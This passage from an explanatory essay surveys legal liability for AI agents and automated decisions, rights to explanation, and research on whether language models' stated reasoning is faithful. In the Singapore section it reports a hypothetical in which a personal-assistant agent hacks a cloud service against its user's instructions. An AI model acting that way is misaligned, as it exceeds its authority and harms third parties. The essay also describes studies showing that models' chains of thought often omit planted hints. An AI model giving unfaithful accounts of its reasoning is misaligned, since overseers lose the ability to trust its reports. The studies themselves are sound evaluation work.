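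He also thought that the majority's question was almost impossible to answer in Quoine's favour. Boonen had supposed that some "unfathomable" market event might one day lead to a trade at his price, so he could not have believed that only a mistake would produce one, even though no such event had ever occurred. This objection has some force, because the less thought a programmer gives to who would accept an absurd price, the safer his firm's profits are, unless a court finds that he ought to have thought about it.

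The majority's approach is more predictable, however. It is easy to say what a reasonable trader would think of a price 250 times too high, but much harder when the price is only double what it should be. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes the same criticism of the dissent.

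### If nobody had chosen the price

The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which they described as always giving the same output for the same input and as unable to develop responses of their own. The judges treated these two properties as the same thing, but a trained model can have the first without the second. Once training has finished, a neural network can give the same answer every time to the same input, although nobody chose that answer. The majority's reasoning depends on the second property, because only then can the output be traced to a decision that a person made.

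Suppose that B2C2 had trained its program by rewarding it for making money, and that the program had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever there were few other orders. Boonen could explain in court why he had chosen 10, but the engineers who trained this program could truthfully say they had never imagined such a price. If a court applied the majority's rule strictly, the trades would stand, and a company would be better protected the less it understood its own software. IMDA also warns that those who control an AI agent might disclaim liability because it behaved unexpectedly.

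Some of the majority's reasoning could still apply to trained models. The judges required knowledge only of a type of mistake, and they counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If tests had shown that the model earned much of its money from other people's malfunctions, and the firm kept using it, a court could well find that the firm knew enough. That would go further than *Quoine*, where the judges had in mind someone who learns of a particular mistake before the contract and lets the program run. But the step would be modest, and it resembles the reply to Matthias that a manufacturer can foresee the kinds of harm a learning lift will cause.

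Lord Mance's test would apply unchanged to a trained model, because it doesn't depend on how the program arrived at its price. A court could use the test to undo a bargain that looks absurd to any informed person, but not to establish what a company knew, which matters in a claim for fraud. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", but no judge in the case tried to say how.

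### The chatbot on an airline's website

Attributing a statement to a company is simpler. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within days and got no refund.

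Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The case is well known for that claim, but the wording is his, not the airline's. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

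Rivers reached this result without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a misleading statement, made without reasonable care, on which the customer reasonably relied. It does not require anyone at the airline to have known the statement was wrong.

The weak point in the decision is its finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, because Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested it. In practice the wrong answer was enough, since the airline did not defend its precautions. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that an occasional false answer does not prove carelessness, and the decision gives little guidance on how to respond to that argument. The decision also does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no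 lawyer, an employee argued the airline's case, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions.

### A software vendor as an employer's agent

Companies also act through other companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the American federal courts, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and other applicants because of race, age and disability. The employers who used the software officially made the hiring decisions, but American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, in the older legal sense of people or companies that act on its behalf.

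In July 2024 a judge in California allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither established that Workday had discriminated or finally decided whether it was an agent.

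In this argument, Workday is the agent and its software is still a tool. Mobley also has an advantage that Quoine lacked, because his central claim is about the software's effect on protected groups and he does not have to prove that anyone at Workday or the employers meant to discriminate. IMDA cites the case when it asks whether employment discrimination law applies directly to a vendor whose product acts for customers rather than merely carrying out their instructions.

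### The UK taskforce's case for existing law

Many legal scholars think that AI is too disruptive for existing liability rules, a view that Herbosch (2025) calls technological exceptionalism in *Liability for AI Agents*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the opposite view in its legal statement of 7 July 2026. It defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which, SCL reports, means that its outputs are unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control. Boonen's program had none of these features in any strong form, so the taskforce was addressing the systems that *Quoine* did not cover.

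The statement is not law and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, but judges are likely to take it seriously. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, English courts have adopted the taskforce's earlier views on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* also discussed the taskforce's 2019 statement.

The taskforce confirms that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Mandagere (2026) points out in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a company can still be vicariously liable if a person causes harm by using AI negligently. A company also can't blame its chatbot, because the chatbot is not a legal person and cannot be liable in its place.

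The final statement adds another route to compensation that was missing from the January draft. It covers non-delegable duties, which stay with a person or organisation even if someone else does the work. For example, employers must provide a safe system of work, and hospitals must keep their patients safe. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) using another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step. The patient would not have to work out whether the trust or the developer was to blame, and the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer.

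Non-delegable duties are valuable for patients and employees, but they would not usually help the owner of a car scraped by a driverless van, because a delivery company does not ordinarily owe other road users such a duty. It is also uncertain whether an organisation would be liable if both it and the developer had been careful. English courts have generally used these duties to make an organisation answer for somebody else's carelessness, and a tool may give a wrong diagnosis without anyone having been careless.

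An opaque system can make it hard to prove that someone's carelessness caused the harm, but the taskforce considers the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other areas. It now also points to the principle of material contribution, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. Suppose three firms each carelessly made the van worse at detecting obstacles, and any two of their failures would have been enough to cause the scrape. Each firm could say that the scrape would have happened even without its failure. Under the principle, the owner may only need to show that each failure materially contributed to the damage. Courts already apply this principle to industrial diseases and medical negligence, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they should not apply it to AI.

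Material contribution solves only part of the problem. It applies to firms that have breached a duty of care, so the owner must first prove that the firms were careless, which may require records that only they have. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, raised a similar concern before the final statement came out. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said in *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* that it needed to be easier to prove what had caused the harm and who should pay.

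**Defamation.** English defamation law does not generally require the publisher to have known that a statement was false, so a lot depends on who counts as its publisher. The taskforce's draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread other people's material and have some statutory protection. This distinction is hard to apply to a sentence that no person wrote. Under the final statement, the test is therefore whether someone participated in the publication or authorised it. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to meet this test if it reviews the system's output before publication or deliberately uses the system to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. The first criterion could discourage companies from checking what their systems write, although many that don't check would meet the second.

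The taskforce applies similar reasoning to other false statements. SCL reports that a company may be liable for negligent misstatement or deceit if it adopted or authorised an AI-generated statement, or held it out as its own. For negligent misstatement, the result is much the same as in *Moffatt*. Deceit is harder to prove, because it requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Adopting a chatbot's words does not give a company a dishonest state of mind, so a claimant would face the same problem as Quoine.

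### An agent that ignores its instructions

The Singapore working group, which met between March and May 2026, reached a similar conclusion to the taskforce, but with more reservations. Most members thought existing law could deal with many cases. If an AI agent does what its user told it to, a court can "look through" the agent to the user's intention. Existing law is harder to apply when the agent departs from its instructions.

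IMDA illustrates this with the example of Alice, who uses an AI agent as a personal assistant. She instructs it to ask her before it does anything high-impact. One evening she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her payment details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the service. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, and some of them lose money to identity thieves.

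It would be strange to attribute an intention to hack to Alice, or to the company that sold her the agent. The victims would probably sue for negligence instead, but the group identified several obstacles. The company may not have had a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty of care. If the company tested the agent properly and gave Alice reasonable ways to supervise it, it may not have breached any duty. A court might also decide that hacking was too remote from the ordinary use of a personal assistant for the loss to be foreseeable.

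Some members replied that the type of harm only has to be foreseeable, as with the Law Commission's domestic robot. For example, a company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that people may lose money, even if it never imagined the agent would steal from their accounts. This is a good answer in some cases, but courts have to decide how broadly to describe a type of harm. If "financial loss" is specific enough, nearly everything an agent does with money is foreseeable.

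The Singapore group was less confident than the taskforce about proof. Some members agreed that courts could handle the evidence with familiar tools, but others thought AI much harder than anything courts had dealt with. An expert can examine ordinary code for an error, but the fault in a trained system may lie in its training data, and nobody can say definitively how many examples would have been enough. Members also disagreed about the companies that develop general-purpose models. The taskforce thinks these developers will generally be less exposed when harm results from unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of their models. Some of the group likewise thought it unrealistic to expect developers to anticipate every use, while others replied that developers have the most control over how a model behaves.

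Neither document can specify how much care a company must take. Courts will have to decide this case by case, drawing on professional standards where they exist. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, for example, has issued guidance on using AI. The standard of care may also require professionals to use AI, since the taskforce warns that they could be liable for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have done so.

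Alice's case is hardest if everyone took reasonable care. Some members of the group suggested learning from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Its rule makes a landowner strictly liable if something dangerous escapes from the land. Other members were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things, and worried that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safety no better than those that do not. The reply was that even a careful company knows it is deploying something unpredictable. The group considered compromises, such as capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, but recommended none.

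Companies can settle much of this among themselves by contract, usually to the disadvantage of whoever has the least bargaining power. The company that supplied Alice's agent had stated in its terms that the agent might act unexpectedly and that she would be responsible if it did. Singapore law limits such disclaimers in some cases, but the group was unsure whether it goes far enough. Alice's contract does not bind the cloud service or the people whose data leaked, so they can still sue. A court would then have to decide whether any of the careful parties should bear their losses.

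## A refused phone contract: the right to have an automated decision explained

A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria, identified as CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It did so because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know why she had been turned down, whereas Jake Moffatt wanted money from Air Canada, which the tribunal could award without knowing how the chatbot worked.

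CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how it had reached this result. The company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. It went to court, arguing that telling her more would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had not told her enough, and that decision became final. The company still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted this. CK then went to a Vienna court, which asked the EU's highest court what exactly the company had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the federal court's decision.

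### Whether European law contains such a right

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 entitles that person to give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law and create no rights themselves. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" but does not define that phrase.

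In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Legislators had mentioned explanation in a recital but left it out of Article 22. The three also read "the logic involved" as a general description of the system, partly because the GDPR uses the same words for what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything about them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that this information is "meaningful", as the GDPR requires, only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

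The Court of Justice took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It held that people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in their own case.

CK's claim also depended on an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The phone company had refused her, not Dun & Bradstreet. A credit agency could therefore say it had made no decision, while its client could say it didn't know how the score worked. The court closed this gap in 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. A lender that treats the score as one piece of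 evidence among many may still fall outside the rule.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise between the member states' governments appears to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Under the ruling, a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language. The customer should be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should also be able to understand how it used them. The company must explain this even if its system is complicated.

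An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that CK receive the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted as the same. She would also get a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the GDPR, because they are not concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

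This makes sense for most customers, but an adviser who had the formula and CK's data could have recalculated her score, which a plain summary does not allow. CK had good reason to doubt what the company told her, because the score it disclosed did not fit the refusal. The court said that the company must explain any such discrepancy and that CK has a separate right to see her data and make sure they are correct, but it did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself.

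The court was stricter about trade secrets. It held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Dun & Bradstreet therefore can't decide by itself to withhold its formula from CK, though the regulator or court may still do so.

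### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

An American defendant got much less of an explanation in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, rated him as high-risk, and the judge referred to this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer treated the weights the program gave to different factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it had arrived at the rating.

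Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, and lost. The court noted that he could check the information about him that the program used. The sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence, and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court did require future reports to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret and that the program identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.

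Checking the inputs would have let Loomis correct a mistake in his criminal record, but not object that the program gave too much weight to his age. Stewart (2026) notes in *Beyond Explanation*, a study of legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, that Loomis could not challenge the score without the weights. The warnings did not fix this, because a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. And no one could test the judge's statement that the score had made no difference.

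### Article 86 of the AI Act

A judge sentenced Loomis, so a right that covers only fully automated decisions might not have helped him. A right in the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, which applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems. Anyone who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

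Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. In a case like CK's, the phone company, as the deployer, would have to give this explanation. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so she would probably still rely on the GDPR. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

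It is unclear when this right begins. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline last updated October 2026) gives the Act's general date of application as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's published list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring.

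### Two true explanations of one refusal

The Court of Justice suggested telling CK how different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already proposed this method, called counterfactual explanation, in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the facts would have changed the outcome, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £4,000 more. The bank can produce one without analysing the model's internal workings, by running the model on altered versions of the application until it finds a small change that reverses the decision.

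Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expressed this search as an optimisation problem:

> minimise over *x′*, maximise over *λ*:  *λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real application, *x′* is an altered one, *f* is the model's score and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises an altered application for missing the required score, and *d* penalises it for differing from the real one. The number *λ* determines how much a miss counts, and the search raises it until the miss is negligible. To measure the difference, the method divides the change in each item by that item's typical spread among the bank's customers, and adds up the results:

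> *d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance between a customer's value and the median value.

Suppose a bank scores each applicant by subtracting twice her debts from her income, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. She scores 30 − 24 = 6, and the bank refuses her. The MAD is £8,000 for income and £5,000 for debts.

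| Change to the application | New score | Distance from the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Income £4,000 higher | 10 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Debts £2,000 lower | 10 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Income £2,000 higher and debts £1,000 lower | 10 | 2/8 + 1/5 = 0.45 |

The bank would have lent to her if she had either earned £4,000 more or owed £2,000 less. The formula selects the reduction in debt because its distance, 0.40, is the shortest that brings her score to 10. If *λ* is only 1, the search stops at a reduction of £1,975, which gives her a score of 9.95, and she would still be refused. If *λ* is 10, it stops at £1,997.50, and higher values bring the reduction as close to £2,000 as required.

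This choice depends partly on how much the debts of the bank's customers vary. If they varied less, with a MAD of £3,000, the same £2,000 would count as 0.67 and the formula would select income instead, even though the applicant and the bank's lending rule were unchanged.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why it matters which counterfactual a person receives. If she wants recourse, which means knowing what to do differently next time, she needs to hear about things she can change, such as her debts, but to contest the decision and have it revoked, she often needs to hear about things she can't change. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience. That is the smallest change, but the employer would also have hired him if he were white. They argue that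 Kenji should be able to rely on this second fact, which he wouldn't learn from an explanation that gave only the smallest change.

The loan applicant could have the same problem without any discrimination. Suppose she earns £36,000 but the bank recorded a lower income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan with an income of £34,000, she will notice the error, because she already earns more than that. If it tells her that she needed £2,000 less debt, she may start paying off her debts without discovering the error.

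An organisation also can't easily list every relevant counterfactual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an applicant would still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but would get an interview if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. With *n* characteristics that each have one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes to test, including single changes, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

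Even a single counterfactual can mislead. The loan applicant will naturally assume that the bank would accept her with any debts below £10,000. That is true of the simple rule above, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows how it can fail for a complex model, whose boundary between approval and refusal may be highly irregular. She might pay off £3,000 and be refused again. She might also have to empty her savings to do it, and the model might count that against her.

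### When explanation methods disagree

Banks can also explain a refusal by ranking the factors behind it, but the ranking depends on the method. SHAP, a popular one, compares an applicant with the average applicant and divides the difference in score among the factors. If the average applicant earns £42,000 and owes £11,000, the average score is 20, 14 points higher than hers. Her lower income accounts for 12 of those points and her higher debts for 2, so income appears to be the main reason for the refusal.

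LIME, another popular method, fits a simple rule to the model's behaviour on applications similar to hers. Here the rule would subtract two points for another £1,000 of debt and add only one for another £1,000 of income, which makes her debts look more important than her income.

Both calculations are correct. One shows why she scored lower than other people, and the other shows what her score is most sensitive to. With a neural network, the methods usually have to approximate, so they may also disagree because one of them is wrong. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called such disagreement "the disagreement problem" in 2022, and found that practitioners often resolved it by personal preference. When a model generates a written explanation of its own decision, there is a further problem that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

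A company that can choose between several true explanations has an incentive to choose a harmless one. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", and propose giving people whichever explanation best helps them understand the reasons for the decision. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant can have grounds for complaint if his race contributed to a rejection, even if it wasn't the main reason.

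### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

The expert in CK's case listed her date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into her score. If Dun & Bradstreet had truthfully told her that she would have passed with an address a few streets away, she would have known why she had failed, and would probably have been angrier than before.

Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that explaining how a model reached a decision does not show that the decision was justified. People tend to judge that by intuition. An applicant can see why a bank would care about her debts, but not why it would care which web browser she uses, even if browser choice predicts missed payments. Intuition can also make people too trusting, since an address may seem reasonable to consider but stand in for race. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted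 developers to document the choices they made in building a model, and why they made them.

A person's action can also be explained without being justified. If a delivery driver reversed without looking because she was late, her lateness explains what she did but doesn't justify it. But she can at least argue about whether being late was a good enough reason. A credit model can't defend its use of addresses, so the people who chose to use the model must defend it.

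For Huang and Grote, justifying a model means justifying its use on everyone it affects. Its developers and users have to show that it predicts reliably and predicts the right thing. In one well-known American case, software estimated how much care patients needed from the cost of their past healthcare, but cost was not the same as need. No patient could have discovered this mismatch from a counterfactual about her own case.

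Some critics think that a right to explanation sets a double standard, because people often give poor reasons for their decisions too. Stewart replies that lawyers can question a human decision-maker under oath but not an algorithm, and that an algorithm makes the same kind of decision about thousands of people. The point about questioning is persuasive in a courtroom but weaker for a €10 phone contract, because nobody would have questioned the shop assistant under oath.

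### Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what people need to contest a decision. According to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, people must understand how the model works and why it reached the decision. Huang and Grote think a person needs only enough evidence of a serious possible error to trigger a review. A statement that the model was very uncertain about her could be enough, even if it doesn't explain the decision.

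Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. They concerned jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, state benefits and online platforms, and 120 of them had ended. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000. Stewart also recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision, and whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system behaved.

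Challengers who had such evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was 94% whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures probably exaggerate the importance of evidence, although Stewart notes that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, which would have the opposite effect. Stewart acknowledges that a strong case may help challengers both obtain evidence and win, and that challengers who obtain evidence but find nothing wrong may drop their cases. The coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system,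 which people with strong cases are more likely to do. Government agencies and well-funded campaign groups had evidence in all 85 of their completed cases, so their resources may explain some of their success. One person did all the coding, and the number of completed cases without evidence is 11 in one part of the analysis and 13 in another.

Stewart did not test counterfactual explanations either. The finding about explanations is still worth taking seriously, because on the usual view the people who received detailed ones should have done noticeably better. But so few people had an explanation and nothing else that the finding only raises doubt about whether explanations are useful, and doesn't prove they are useless.

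*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt counterfactual explanations, which are popular partly because they seem so easy to understand. In its experiment, participants assessed loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. Those who saw counterfactuals understood them less well than other participants understood lists of important factors (*p* = 0.015). However, the participants were playing the lender, and an applicant with a loan at stake might read more carefully. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value to people who want to contest a decision.

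Huang and Grote would let people test the system themselves, as would Stewart. A person would submit altered versions of her own application and see how the result changed, instead of receiving a counterfactual that the company has selected. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria would not need to see the model's code, so testing should also reduce the conflict with trade secrets.

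Companies could cheat by making the test version behave better than the one they use, much as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks to prevent this, and also proposes a limit of 50 queries to stop people using the tests to work out how to game the system. Standard tests for characteristics such as age and sex would take up 10 to 15 queries. The remaining 35 to 40 could cover only a small fraction of the 1,023 combinations of ten characteristics, so Maria would need a fairly good idea of what had gone wrong before she started.

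## Language models explaining themselves: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an explanation of its own output in fluent English, whereas someone else has to explain a credit score. If such explanations were accurate, a rejected job applicant could ask the system why it had turned her down, as the owner of the scraped car could ask the driver. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output.

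### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Anthropic's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the answer and the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1.

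Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating the many human explanations in its training text, but it had to find its own method of doing them without that guidance.

Claude's explanation misdescribes how it produced the answer, but it still justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and see that 95 is correct. A justification is usually all people want for a sum, but it is not enough for a rejected job applicant. An employer can nearly always find a respectable reason for turning someone down, and a discrimination claim often depends on whether that was the real reason.

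When Claude found the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched its internal activity. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led there. The untraced calculation may still have happened, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The method is also too slow for routine use, since analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took them a few hours.

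### Planted hints

An easier way to test an explanation is to add a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by adding misleading cues to test questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning.

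In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test on two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of an accurate one. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

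Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, of which 10,276 involved text hints, and used two methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the main method, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

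| The hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by the main method | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
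| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the main method, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and larger models did not reliably score higher. These scores are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have improved, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

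The two results for the professor show how much that standard matters. The reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not think the conclusion relied on the professor's belief. People do this too when they mention a friend's opinion but say they made up their own minds.

Most users see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions told the models only to choose an option, not to explain their choice, so the gap is less damning than it looks. But it does mean a company would need to keep the reasoning as well as the answer to investigate a complaint.

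A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment from the same year in which models settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it. Lindsey (2026) notes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

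As of 2026, how often models mention a hint in their explanations therefore varies widely between models and between kinds of hint, and even the best model in Young's test left it out in about one case in ten. The tests also cover only influences that the researchers planted, whereas in ordinary use nobody knows in advance what an explanation might have omitted.

### Translating internal activity into text

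If a model's own explanation is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal state directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that does this in plain English. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards them for getting close to the original, which they can do only if the phrases carry enough information about it. The standard measure of success is

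> 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models the tool scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool has led to discoveries. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages when answering someone who wrote in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

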